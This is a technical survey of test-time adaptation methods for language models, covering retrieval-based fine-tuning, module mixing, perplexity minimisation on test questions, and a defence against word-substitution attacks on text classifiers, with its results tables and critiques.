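No signal did nearly as well as simply using the matching module. Removing that module lowered entropy weighting's score by only 0.4 points on the smaller model, which suggests that entropy weighting had seldom given it much weight. The trained retriever made the best use of the matching module on the smaller model, but its score fell by 6 to 8 points without it. Direction did best on both models when the matching module was missing.

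The averages somewhat exaggerate the advantage of the matching module because they count one group of tasks, turning structured data into text, three times. Without that group, the gap between direction and the matching module shrinks from 8.0 to 4.9 points on the smaller model and from 5.8 to 2.6 on the larger one. The mixture did better on some tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the larger model scored 70 with the mixture and 66 with the matching module. Different layers often selected different modules on ARC-Challenge, and in a separate test, forcing all layers to share one selection gave the lowest scores.

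Shao and colleagues take the opposite approach and start from the matching module. Their method, LiST, knows which task an input belongs to. It gives that task's LoRA module a fixed share and divides the remainder among a few similar modules, which yields starting weights α⁰. For each input it then searches for a change δ in

α(δ) = softmax(log α⁰ + δ)

that lowers the uncertainty of the predictions. Three penalties limit the search. They apply when the weights move far from α⁰, when the mixture moves far from the task's own module, and when repeated runs with random variation disagree. If the best candidate doesn't lower the combined loss by a set margin, or violates a limit, the method keeps α⁰.

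On GLUE with Qwen3-8B, the task's own module scored 87.35. Choosing the weights by entropy alone scored only 79.36 and had the highest score on a measure of confident errors. With all the penalties and the fallback, LiST reached 87.70. It kept the starting weights for about 60% of inputs, and always accepting the best candidate instead lowered the score to 82.83. With DeepSeek-7B, LiST gained only 0.1 points over the task's own module, even though its search has to run the model many times for each input.

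The case for mixing is stronger when no matching module exists. Shao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, on four tasks for which they had trained no module. The original model averaged 45.5 and fixed merging methods averaged between 44 and 48, while Tent averaged 52.9 and MEMO 53.4. LiST averaged 56.2 using only modules from other tasks. The largest gain was on word problems with tables, where accuracy rose from 23.1% to 46.6%.

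## Fine-tuning on retrieved text similar to the test input

Just before processing an input, a system can also fine-tune the whole model on similar texts. Bertolissi and colleagues built their merged experts to approximate this procedure with less compute. Hardt and Sun (2023) had tested it on a large scale in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces the basic idea to locally weighted regression in the 1970s. That method fits a separate simple model to the training examples nearest each test input, so even straight-line fits can follow a strongly curved relationship.

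### One gradient step per neighbour

Hardt and Sun retrieved texts from the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text that include web pages, books, patents, emails and program code. Its training set contains 210 million texts and takes up 1.3 terabytes. They trained RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, to turn each text into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and stored the embeddings in a searchable index. For each test text, the procedure has five steps:

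1. Compute the embedding of the test text.
2. Retrieve the 50 training texts with the closest embeddings.
3. Take one gradient step on each of them, starting with the closest.
4. Measure how well the model predicts the test text.
5. Restore the source model.

The training task in step 3 is ordinary next-token prediction. With θ_0 for the source model's weights, n_i for the i-th neighbour and η for the step size, each update is

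θ_i = θ_{i−1} + η ∇ log p(n_i; θ_{i−1}),

apart from some rescaling by the optimiser. The updates change all the weights and use the software's default settings. If a neighbour is too long for the model's context window, the procedure splits it into chunks and takes a step on each.

As with rotation prediction for images, a small training step helps if the gradients of the training loss and the test-input loss point in similar directions. This is likely here when the texts are similar, because both losses come from next-token prediction.

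### Large gains on code, small ones on books

Hardt and Sun tested two sizes of GPT-2 (117 and 774 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) on 42,916 texts, a fifth of the Pile's test set. They report bits per byte, the total negative base-2 log-probability of a text divided by its length in bytes. This is a logarithmic form of perplexity. If a token averages four bytes, a fall from 1.07 to 0.85 bits per byte lowers perplexity per token from about 19 to 11.

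The table gives bits per byte for the larger GPT-2. The two middle columns give results for simpler methods, which either put as many neighbours as fit into the prompt or mix the neighbours' token frequencies into the predictions.

| Test set | No adaptation | Neighbours in prompt | Token frequencies | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GitHub (code) | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
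| Enron emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| European Parliament | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 20 neighbours. The largest gains were on code, emails and parliamentary proceedings, and the smallest on books. BookCorpus2 was the only dataset on which performance got worse. The results on books may be poor because the index embeds only the beginning of a long text, so it matches books by their opening pages, and because training on each retrieved book takes many gradient steps. On BookCorpus2 and Gutenberg, training on the first half of the test text worked better than training on neighbours.

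Mixing in token frequencies achieved about 60% of the gain on GitHub without changing the model. The frequencies had a weight of 2%, which hardly affects a good prediction but limits the loss on a very bad one. If a token makes up 10% of the neighbours' text, the mixture gives it a probability of at least 0.002, so the loss is at most 9 bits, compared with 20 bits for a model that gives it a probability of one in a million. GPT-2 was trained on little code, so it probably gave tiny probabilities to tokens that are common in code. A large part of the gain on GitHub therefore seems to come from correcting how often the model predicts each token, rather than from learning more about programming. On emails, token frequencies achieved about 40% of the gain. They did almost nothing for mathematics or parliamentary proceedings, so the gains there must have another explanation.

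Because the test text served as the search query, the retrieved neighbours could have revealed the text the model had to predict. Hardt and Sun checked this by searching with the first half of each text and evaluating on the second. The results changed by less than 1% on most sets and by up to 2% on a few. This check does not rule out duplicates, because a copy found through its first half also contains the second half. About 4% of sampled validation texts had a near-exact match in the index. If these texts have typical length and difficulty, they could explain at most 4 percentage points of a fall of about 20%, even if the model predicted them perfectly after training. The share of near-exact matches may well be higher for code, which programmers often copy.

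### The 2025 reproduction

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the study with 20 neighbours instead of 50. They tested the small GPT-2 on seven parts of the Pile and the larger models on two or three. The table gives bits per byte after training as a percentage of the value before training, so figures above 100 mean the model got worse.

| Model and study | GitHub | European Parliament | Mathematics |
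|---|---|---|---|
| Larger GPT-2, original | 26 | 59 | 70 |
| Larger GPT-2, reproduction | 27 | 65 | 72 |
| GPT-Neo, original | 75 | 101 | 101 |
| GPT-Neo, reproduction | 73 | 113 | 101 |

With the small GPT-2, all seven scores improved, ranging from 51% of the starting value on GitHub to 96% on a collection of books. The pattern matched the original, although Hardt and Sun had reached 36% on GitHub. Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to using fewer neighbours. This explanation fits the small model's results, but the larger GPT-2 did almost as well on GitHub with 20 neighbours as with 50. GPT-Neo's poor result on parliamentary proceedings comes from only 31 test texts, so the difference between 101% and 113% may not be meaningful.

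The reproduction supports the main finding that training on neighbours lowers perplexity, and that it helps more when the model has not been trained on the Pile. It also partly supports the claim that a model not trained on the Pile can catch up with one that was. On GitHub, the larger GPT-2 improved from 1.954 to 0.527 bits per byte, close to but still worse than GPT-Neo's 0.424. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the comparisons with simpler methods or test the claim that training from the closest neighbour to the farthest works much better than the reverse order. They added a newer reasoning model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose bits per byte on mathematics fell to 78% of the starting value.

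Processing time varied widely between inputs. With 20 neighbours and an older graphics processor, the small GPT-2 took 13 seconds for a Wikipedia text and more than 12 minutes for a book. GPT-Neo took about 93 seconds for a mathematics text on a faster processor. Retrieval added comparatively little time, about 5 seconds in the reproduction and 1.35 seconds in the original, where 180 servers shared the index.

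### Redundant neighbours and SIFT

Nearest-neighbour search compares each text with the query but not with the texts already chosen, so it can select texts that repeat each other. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about Michael Jordan's age and how many children he has. The two closest texts give his age and his date of birth, so the second adds almost nothing. A better choice is one text about his age and one about his children.

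If an index contains many copies of the closest text, a search for 50 neighbours may return the same text 50 times. Hübotter and colleagues simulated this case by training GPT-2 on the closest neighbour 50 times in a row, which raised bits per byte, where lower is better, to 133% of the starting value.

Their method, SIFT, chooses texts by how much they reduce uncertainty about the prompt. It uses a simple linear model on top of the embeddings as a stand-in for the language model. For embeddings of length 1, the uncertainty left after selecting a set of texts is

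σ² = 1 − kᵀ(K + λ′I)⁻¹k,

where k lists the cosine similarities between the prompt and the selected texts, K contains the similarities among those texts, and λ′ is a constant. SIFT repeatedly adds the text that lowers σ² the most. In a Gaussian model, this is the same as choosing the text with the highest information gain about the response, and this gain is the text's relevance minus its redundancy with the texts already selected.

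Suppose text A has a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt, its paraphrase A′ has 0.78, and text B has 0.5. The similarity between A and A′ is 0.95, the similarity between A and B is 0, and λ′ is 0.1.

| Selected texts | Remaining uncertainty σ² |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A | 0.42 |
| A and A′ | 0.39 |
| A and B | 0.19 |

Nearest-neighbour search picks A and A′, whereas SIFT picks A and B. SIFT may also select the same text again if another gradient step on it would help more than a step on any new text. A larger λ′ favours relevance and repetition, and a smaller one favours variety. SIFT chooses only among the 200 nearest neighbours to keep out irrelevant texts. With up to 1,000 candidates, it takes less than 5% longer than nearest-neighbour search.

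Hübotter and colleagues prove that SIFT's uncertainty approaches the lowest level that the available texts allow, with the gap shrinking roughly as log n/√n, where n is the number of selections. Nearest-neighbour search has no such guarantee, as the duplicates show. The proof assumes that each additional text helps less than the one before, and it covers the linear stand-in rather than the fine-tuned language model.

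The following table gives bits per byte on the Pile after 50 gradient steps, as a percentage of the source model's value.

| Model | Closest text 50 times | 50 nearest texts | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 133.3 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| GPT-2, larger | 153.3 | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 256.6 | 91.6 | 85.7 |

On the small GPT-2, SIFT's lead over nearest neighbours was widest for research grant summaries (53.8% for SIFT against 84.9%) and patents (62.9% against 80.3%). The two methods performed almost equally on court opinions and mathematics. With Phi-3, which Hübotter and colleagues tested on only about 180 texts, much of SIFT's advantage came from code (46.5% against 80.8%).

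They also contradict Hardt and Sun on the order of training, finding in their experiments that reversing it made no difference. No later test has settled the disagreement. If the order doesn't matter, a system could save time by processing several neighbours in one batch.

The uncertainty estimate σ_n can also be used to determine when to stop fine-tuning. The system forecasts the improvement after n texts as 1/σ_n and stops when this falls below αn, where α is the minimum forecast improvement per text. The estimate had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the model's actual error, and stopping early was slightly better than using the same number of steps for every prompt.

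### Distribution shift or access to more data

A model that trains on 50 relevant texts has more information than one that doesn't, so a lower perplexity alone does not show that it has adapted to a distribution shift. GPT-Neo helps to distinguish adaptation from the effect of extra information, because it had already trained on every text in the index. It gained nothing on parliamentary proceedings and mathematics, while the larger GPT-2 model improved by 30 to 41%. GPT-2's gains on these sets therefore seem to come from training on kinds of text it had rarely or never seen. This is adaptation to a distribution shift, but training on the same kinds of text in advance would have had the same effect.

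On GitHub code, however, GPT-Neo's bits per byte still fell by a quarter, although the neighbours contained nothing new to the model. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that does not involve distribution shift. They argue that even large models are too small to represent everything in their training data equally well, and that training at test time concentrates their limited capacity on the concepts the current input needs. In their theoretical model, this lowers the error on inputs from the training distribution.

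An alternative to fine-tuning is to put the retrieved texts in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. This hardly helped in Hardt and Sun's experiments, but GPT-2's context window could hold only some of the texts. According to *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching* (2026), models also often need training with retrieved text before they can make full use of it.

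Hübotter and colleagues repeated the comparison with texts chosen by SIFT. The scores are again percentages of the source model's bits per byte.

| Test set | GPT-2, in prompt | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Phi-3, in prompt | Phi-3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 89.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics | 100.4 | 70.1 | 100.8 | 75.3 |
| GitHub | 74.5 | 28.6 | 71.3 | 46.5 |
| Wikipedia | 77.4 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
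| Common Crawl | 93.4 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 93.7 |
| PubMed abstracts | 91.8 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 89.5 |

For GPT-2, fine-tuning on the retrieved texts worked far better than putting them in the prompt. For Phi-3, a much stronger model with a context window four times as long, the overall difference was smaller than the margin of error. Putting the texts in the prompt worked better for web pages and medical abstracts, and fine-tuning worked better for mathematics and code. Phi-3 did better with SIFT's texts in the prompt (87.1%, where lower is better) than after fine-tuning on the 50 nearest texts (91.6%), so for this model the choice of texts mattered at least as much as how they were used.

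Fine-tuning brought Phi-3 to 0.595 bits per byte, below the 0.629 of Gemma-2, which is seven times its size but had no access to the retrieved texts. All these results measure how well a model predicts existing text, and Hardt and Sun acknowledge that the results don't show whether it solves more problems or writes better code. Bertolissi and colleagues found that a clear fall in perplexity came with a gain of less than one point on multiple-choice questions, which suggests caution about assuming such improvements.

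### Training on passages that are already in the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages for each question and puts them in the prompt. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, add a training step before the answer. Their method, TTARAG, splits each passage p_i in two, usually at the first punctuation mark, and trains the model to predict the second part from the first part and the question q:

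L = −Σ_i log P(second part of p_i | first part of p_i, q; θ).

The main experiments use three passages per question. The adapted model then answers with all the retrieved passages in its prompt, and the system restores the original weights before the next question. The unadapted model gets the same passages, so any gain must come from the change in weights, not extra information.

The tests used two sets of biomedical questions and CRAG, a set of 2,706 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general topics. A larger language model judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes results for when the user requests step-by-step reasoning in the prompt.

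| Model | Method | CRAG | BioASQ | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passages in prompt | 29.8 | 55.6 | 46.6 |
| | With step-by-step reasoning | 31.6 | 54.6 | 50.8 |
| | With TTARAG | 31.9 | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Passages in prompt | 27.8 | 54.1 | 47.6 |
| | With step-by-step reasoning | 29.1 | 55.1 | 48.2 |
| | With TTARAG | 30.5 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Passages in prompt | 22.0 | 51.4 | 19.8 |
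| | With step-by-step reasoning | 23.6 | 44.3 | 22.4 |
| | With TTARAG | 25.7 | 58.4 | 44.8 |

On CRAG, the gains were 2 to 4 points. With Llama-3.1, TTARAG answered about eight more questions correctly than step-by-step reasoning did, and on the general topics it scored slightly below the unadapted model (41.5% against 42.4%).

The gains on biomedical questions were much larger, up to 25 points, but they may not all come from better use of medical text. PubMedQA answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so ChatGLM3's initial accuracy of 19.8% is worse than random guessing. The model probably often failed to give one of these answers, or strongly favoured a rare one. A few gradient steps could correct either problem without teaching the model any medicine. Counting how often each model gave each answer before and after adaptation would show how much of the gain came from such corrections.

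Splitting the passages helped a little. Llama-3.1 scored 30.8% on CRAG when adapted with ordinary next-token prediction on whole passages, about halfway between its scores with no adaptation and with TTARAG. With three passages, TTARAG took 2.45 seconds per question, compared with 0.36 without adaptation and 4.32 for step-by-step reasoning.

### Learning to read from generated questions

A passage can also supply training questions. Banerjee, Gokhale and Baral (2021), in *Self-Supervised Test-Time Learning for Reading Comprehension*, trained a question answering model this way, without any questions written by people. Their programs pick a possible answer in a passage, such as a name or place, and turn the rest of the sentence into a question. For example, one program turned a sentence about the Normans' descent from Norse raiders into the question "What was someone descended from?", with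 the answer "Norse".

For each test passage, the system trains BERT-Large on such pairs and then answers the real questions about that passage. It can also retrieve up to 500 similar Wikipedia paragraphs and generate questions from those. The table gives F1 scores. In the last four rows, the model had first trained on 100,000 generated pairs from Wikipedia.

| Training | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
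| Generated questions before use only | 59.1 | 37.6 |
| Test passage alone | 59.8 | 37.5 |
| All test passages together | 68.2 | 43.5 |
| Similar passages | 78.3 | 50.7 |
| Similar passages, online | 80.4 | 53.2 |

Training on the test passage alone was no better than training only in advance, so nearly all of the improvement came from retrieving similar passages. In the online version, the layer that marks the answer keeps its updates from earlier passages, which added another 2 to 3 points.

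The best version beat the previous best method that used no human-written questions by 7.8 points on SQuAD. An ordinary BERT-Large, trained on SQuAD's human-written questions, still scored 91.1. Banerjee and colleagues found that their model too often answered with a name, even when the question asked whether something was easier or harder. This is consistent with its training, since most of the programs generate questions about names. The process took around 5 minutes per passage, or about 45 seconds for each real question.

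### Repairing the input instead of the model

Predicting hidden words can also help defend a text classifier against attacks. The attacker replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, though a human reader would still understand the text. In an example from *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023), the attacker replaces "manager" with "governance" and "win" with "getting" in a football report, and the classifier relabels the report from sports to world news.

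McDermott and colleagues adapt the input sentence rather than the classifier. Their method hides each word in turn and has BERT predict it. Words with a high prediction loss are candidates for replacement, starting with the highest. For each, the method goes through BERT's 50 most likely suggestions and takes the first whose similarity in meaning to the current word is at least two standard deviations above the average for all word pairs. It replaces at most three words. In the football report, it restores "manager" and changes "getting" to "victory", and the classifier again gives the right answer.

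They tested it on 1,000 successful attacks of each kind, using news reports and business reviews. The method corrected 79.0% of the attacks by a program called TextFooler on news reports and 75.6% of those on reviews. For PWWS, an older program, it corrected 68.8% and 65.7%. It also introduced errors in 1.8% of the unaltered news reports and 1.3% of the unaltered reviews that the classifier had got right. On these figures, the method improves overall accuracy only if successful attacks make up more than about 2% of the inputs.

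The repair failed mainly when the attack had made the classifier confident in the wrong answer. The attacker can keep changing words until the answer flips, but the defence has no access to the classifier's output, so it can't use that output to decide when it has changed enough. Neither attack program was designed with this defence in mind. An attacker who knew about it could choose replacements to which BERT assigns high probability, which the method would be unlikely to change.

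## Training on the wording of the test questions: input perplexity minimisation

Retrieval needs a collection of relevant texts, which an operator may not have. A model can instead train on the wording of the test questions, without the answers. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this idea called TLM, which trains the model to lower its perplexity on the questions. The hope is that a model that gets better at predicting questions about farming, for example, will also get better at answering them.

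### The loss and the selection rule

TLM freezes the model's weights Θ and trains a LoRA correction ΔΘ to minimise S(x) · PPL(x; Θ + ΔΘ), the perplexity of a question x multiplied by a weight S(x). The weight is

S(x) = λ · PPL(x) / P₀ if PPL(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise,

with λ = 0.1 and P₀ = e³, or about 20. TLM therefore skips questions that the model already predicts well and emphasises those it finds surprising. The gradient of the perplexity is itself proportional to the perplexity, so the pull on the weights grows with its square. A question with a perplexity of 100 pulls 16 times as hard as one with a perplexity of 25, before the optimiser rescales the gradients.

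EATA does the opposite and skips inputs with uncertain predictions, because it trains the model on its own predictions, and uncertain ones are more likely to be wrong. TLM trains the model on the actual words of the question, which are equally reliable targets whether the question's perplexity is high or low.

The selection rule improves the results only slightly. With Llama3-8B on geography questions, the main score rose from 0.2450 to 0.3190 without the rule and to 0.3212 with it. The rule skipped fewer than 5% of the questions. Hu and colleagues chose P₀ from five candidates by comparing scores on the test answers.

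### When a better prediction of the question improves the answer

Let g be the gradient of log P(x), the log-probability of the question, and h the gradient of log P(y|x), the log-probability of the correct answer y. A small training step of size η on the question changes the weights by ηg, which changes log P(y|x) by roughly η⟨g, h⟩. The step helps if this inner product is positive, as with rotation prediction on images.

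Hu and colleagues measured the inner product for Llama3.1-8B on 400 batches of 50 question–answer pairs. It was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches, that is, in 395 of them. With gradients averaged over a batch, the product is

(1/2500) Σ_i Σ_j ⟨g_i, h_j⟩,

where i runs over the questions and j over the answers. Only 50 of these 2,500 terms pair a question with its own answer. The result therefore supports training on many questions from a subject to improve answers in that subject, which is what TLM does. It reveals much less about whether training on one question improves the answer to that question.

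Batch averages can almost all be positive even when many of the individual values are negative. As a rough calculation, suppose that each batch value were the mean of 50 independent values from a normal distribution. Then 98.75% of the means would be positive if only about 62% of the individual values were positive. A step on a single question could therefore make its answer less likely in more than a third of cases.

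Xu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of probabilities. Since P(y|x) = P(x, y) / P(x), and training on the question raises P(x), the answer becomes more likely only if the joint probability rises by a larger factor:

P′(x, y) / P(x, y) > P′(x) / P(x).

Since P(y|x) = P(x, y)/P(x), it falls by a third if the question becomes three times as likely but the question and answer together become only twice as likely. For small steps this is the same condition as before, because the step changes log P(x) by η‖g‖² and log P(x, y) by η(‖g‖² + ⟨g, h⟩), so log P(y|x) changes by η⟨g, h⟩. The ratio also applies to large steps. It shows that a falling training loss is no evidence of success, because the loss depends only on the denominator, P(x).

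Hu and colleagues did find that question perplexity and answer perplexity rose and fell together during training in all four subjects they tested.

### AdaptEval, offline and online

To test TLM, Hu and colleagues assembled AdaptEval from ten public datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. Four cover geography, agriculture, medicine and finance, three contain general instructions, and three test reasoning. They scored the first seven with ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored the reasoning sets by exact match.

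The main experiments are offline. In the online version, the model updates once every 100 questions. The table gives ROUGE-Lsum for Llama3-8B.

| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.2450 | 0.0834 | 0.1265 | 0.2329 |
| Tent, offline | 0.0778 | 0.0067 | 0.0105 | 0.0372 |
| EATA, offline | 0.2081 | 0.0017 | 0.0127 | 0.1257 |
| COME, offline | 0.0048 | 0.0039 | 0.0301 | 0.0328 |
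| TLM, offline | 0.3212 | 0.1319 | 0.2372 | 0.3242 |
| Tent, online | 0.0804 | 0.0112 | 0.0142 | 0.0489 |
| EATA, online | 0.1008 | 0.0186 | 0.0202 | 0.0815 |
| TLM, online | 0.2787 | 0.1579 | 0.1340 | 0.2455 |

Offline TLM improved all four tested models in all four subjects, by 16% to 98% of the starting score, although the paper gives the minimum as 20%. Llama3-8B's online gain was 44% of its offline gain in geography, 14% in finance and 7% in medicine. Its online gain was larger than its offline gain in agriculture, so more training is not always better.

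Part of the difference is due to the protocol, because the online model answers its first 100 questions before any update and makes at most 50 updates. It also trains on fewer questions, 1,514 compared with 4,772 offline. Hu and colleagues explain that later questions become easier to predict, so their perplexity drops below the threshold. This need not mean that the model has learned much about the subject. The sample question from the medicine set opens with a generic instruction to answer as a doctor. If all the questions share this opening, the model could learn it within a few updates, which would lower the perplexity of every later question.

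Hu and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 50 for the reasoning sets. Exact match on GSM8K rose by 0.5 points for both Llama2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6 for Llama3-8B and 13.4 for Llama3.2-3B. The result for Llama3.2-3B is an outlier, as the smallest model went from 77.6% to 91.0% and overtook all the others. Tent and COME did slightly better than TLM with Qwen on GSM8K (84.6% and 85.6% against 84.2%), so entropy minimisation does not always damage a language model.

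### Knowledge or style

A higher ROUGE-Lsum score does not necessarily mean that an answer contains more correct information. The score combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the answer contains), so it penalises long answers. Suppose an answer contains 15 of the reference's 20 words in the right order. Cutting the answer from 200 words to 40 while keeping those 15 raises its score from 0.14 to 0.50 without adding any facts.

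Chat models tend to write long, structured answers, and training on short questions in plain prose could make their answers shorter and plainer. This may explain much of the gain in agriculture, where the sample reference answer is a single sentence and unadapted models score below 0.1. Comparing answer lengths before and after adaptation would show how much of the gain comes from this change.

Matching some of the reference answers is also poor evidence of specialist knowledge. ChatGPT wrote the medicine dialogues, so a higher score there means a closer match to ChatGPT's wording. The finance set includes general tasks, such as putting together an outfit for a Halloween party.

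Gains in ROUGE-Lsum did not always come with gains in BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of text. Both metrics improved for Llama3-8B in medicine, where BLEURT rose from −0.75 to −0.48. For Llama3.2-3B in geography, however, ROUGE-Lsum rose from 0.2395 to 0.2893 while BLEURT fell from −0.68 to −0.73. The two metrics diverged most clearly for Tent with Qwen in agriculture, where ROUGE-Lsum rose from 0.0981 to 0.1180 but BLEURT fell from −0.72 to −1.16. These metrics do not check facts, so it remains unclear whether TLM makes answers more accurate in the four subjects.

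### Entropy minimisation on generated text

To apply Tent to language models, Hu and colleagues had the model generate 80 tokens for each question and lowered the entropy of its predictions for those tokens. EATA used the same 80 tokens, or 30 for Llama2-13B to save memory.

This version is more prone to collapse than the original. A model that repeats the same phrase can predict each next token with near certainty, so repetition gives very low entropy. Each update also changes which tokens the model would generate. The correct gradient for a sequence includes a term for this, but the loss treats the 80 tokens as fixed and so omits it.

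Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later showed that collapse is not inevitable. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, they ran the same methods online with Llama-3.1-8B, in a single pass through the questions. TLM's first author, Jinwu Hu, also worked on this study, so it probably applied TLM correctly. The first four columns give ROUGE-Lsum, and the last gives accuracy in percent.

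| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.2441 | 0.0876 | 0.1356 | 0.2251 | 82.5 |
| Tent | 0.2682 | 0.0624 | 0.1448 | 0.2140 | 70.2 |
| EATA | 0.2757 | 0.0626 | 0.1455 | 0.1886 | 75.1 |
| COME | 0.2636 | 0.0407 | 0.1382 | 0.0699 | 75.6 |
| TLM | 0.2620 | 0.0956 | 0.1372 | 0.2295 | 85.1 |

Tent's average score over the four subjects hardly changed (0.1724 against 0.1731), and in geography it scored higher than TLM. In the online test by Hu and colleagues, Tent had lost most of its score. The two studies used different versions of Llama and probably different settings.

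TLM also gained less, raising its average over the four subjects by 5%, compared with 19% in the earlier online test and 47% offline. The 5% figure is probably the most realistic for an operator who has to answer each question as it arrives, because it comes from the strictest protocol. On GSM8K, TLM gained 2.6 points while Tent lost 12.

### Combining question perplexity with answer entropy

TLM trains only on questions and does not directly control the answers. *You only need 4 extra tokens* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss on the first few tokens of the answer. Its method, SyTTA, makes one pass over a set of questions, freezes the resulting weights and then answers the same questions. It restores the source model before moving to another domain.

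For each question, the model generates a prefix of k tokens, usually 4 or 16. With p for the source model's distribution over the next token and p′ for the adapted model's, the loss on the prefix is

L_out = Σ_t [H(p′_t) + μ KL(p′_t ‖ p_t)].

With the KL term, the ideal prediction depends on the question, so giving the same answer to everything no longer minimises the loss. If μ is 1 or less, the loss at each position is lowest when the model is certain of the token that the source model ranks first. If μ is greater than 1, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution is a sharpened version of the source model's. With μ = 2, for example, this distribution is proportional to p², which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

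SyTTA adds this answer loss to a question loss, the average negative log-probability of the question's tokens, with weights that change during training. According to Xu, Yao and colleagues, the weights keep the two losses on a comparable scale, but the published formula weights each loss in proportion to its share of the total. A question loss of 1 and an answer loss of 3 get weights of 0.5 and 1.5, so they contribute 0.5 and 4.5. This widens the gap, and only a cap on the ratio of the weights prevents the larger loss from dominating the sum.

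The table gives average ROUGE-Lsum for the four subjects and the three instruction sets. SyTTA uses four tokens here, which the source model generates once in advance.

| Model | Sets | No adaptation | Tent | TLM | SyTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Subjects | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.232 | 0.241 |
| | Instructions | 0.302 | 0.059 | 0.300 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Subjects | 0.165 | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
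| | Instructions | 0.310 | 0.050 | 0.332 | 0.373 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Subjects | 0.170 | 0.189 | 0.238 | 0.270 |
| | Instructions | 0.310 | 0.243 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Subjects | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.254 | 0.271 |
| | Instructions | 0.318 | 0.230 | 0.356 | 0.379 |

In the four subjects, TLM alone achieved most of SyTTA's gain over the unadapted model. In medicine, it did better than SyTTA with all four models in this configuration. The answer loss made a larger difference on the instruction sets, especially with the Llama models. On Dolly, a set of instructions written by people, TLM lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 0.307 to 0.248, while SyTTA raised it to 0.341.

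The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 120% for Qwen-2.5-7B in agriculture with four extra tokens. In the detailed results, four tokens gave gains of 87% or 106%, depending on which model generated the prefix, and the only gain above 120% came with sixteen tokens.

Training on sixteen tokens usually worked no better than training on four, and often worked worse. Xu, Yao and colleagues found that entropy is highest at the start of an answer and then drops quickly, so the first tokens carry most of the training signal. These tokens also determine how an answer opens, for example with a direct reply or a preamble. Training on four of them seems unlikely to teach a model much about agriculture, so SyTTA's results are further reason to suspect that ROUGE-Lsum rewards a change of style.

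### Adapting to one prompt

A service whose users ask unrelated questions may have no set of related questions to train on. It can instead adapt the model to a single prompt, answer it and then reset the model. The gradient then comes from one prompt, without the averaging over a batch that made the inner product reliably positive.

*SLOT* (2025) limits the risk by training very few parameters. It adds one vector δ to the features H that the model's last layer computes for each token, just before the output matrix W turns them into logits:

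logits = W(H + δ).

The vector δ starts at zero. The method computes H once for the prompt, takes about three gradient steps on δ to make the prompt more likely, and then uses the same δ for every token of the answer. Because the method reuses H, five steps lengthened the total running time by only 8%.

The added term Wδ is the same at every position, so SLOT makes some tokens more likely and others less likely throughout the answer, regardless of context. The gradient depends on the difference between the tokens that occur in the prompt and the probabilities the model gave them, so tokens that occur more often than the model predicted tend to become more likely. This probably explains two effects observed on GSM8K. Words such as "think" and "reasoning" gained the most, and the prompt template is likely to contain them because it asks for a reasoning process. The end-of-text marker, which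 prompts do not contain, lost the most. Suppressing it leads to longer answers, which can help with arithmetic.

SLOT raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.5% to 66.2%. The share of answers in the required format also rose, so part of the gain came from following instructions rather than better arithmetic. Across twelve models, the average gain was 0.5 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 2.9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, it was 6.4 points, but this test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In the main results, a small DeepSeek model solved one more AIME problem with SLOT than without, but it gained nothing in a second run with the same number of steps and learning rate.

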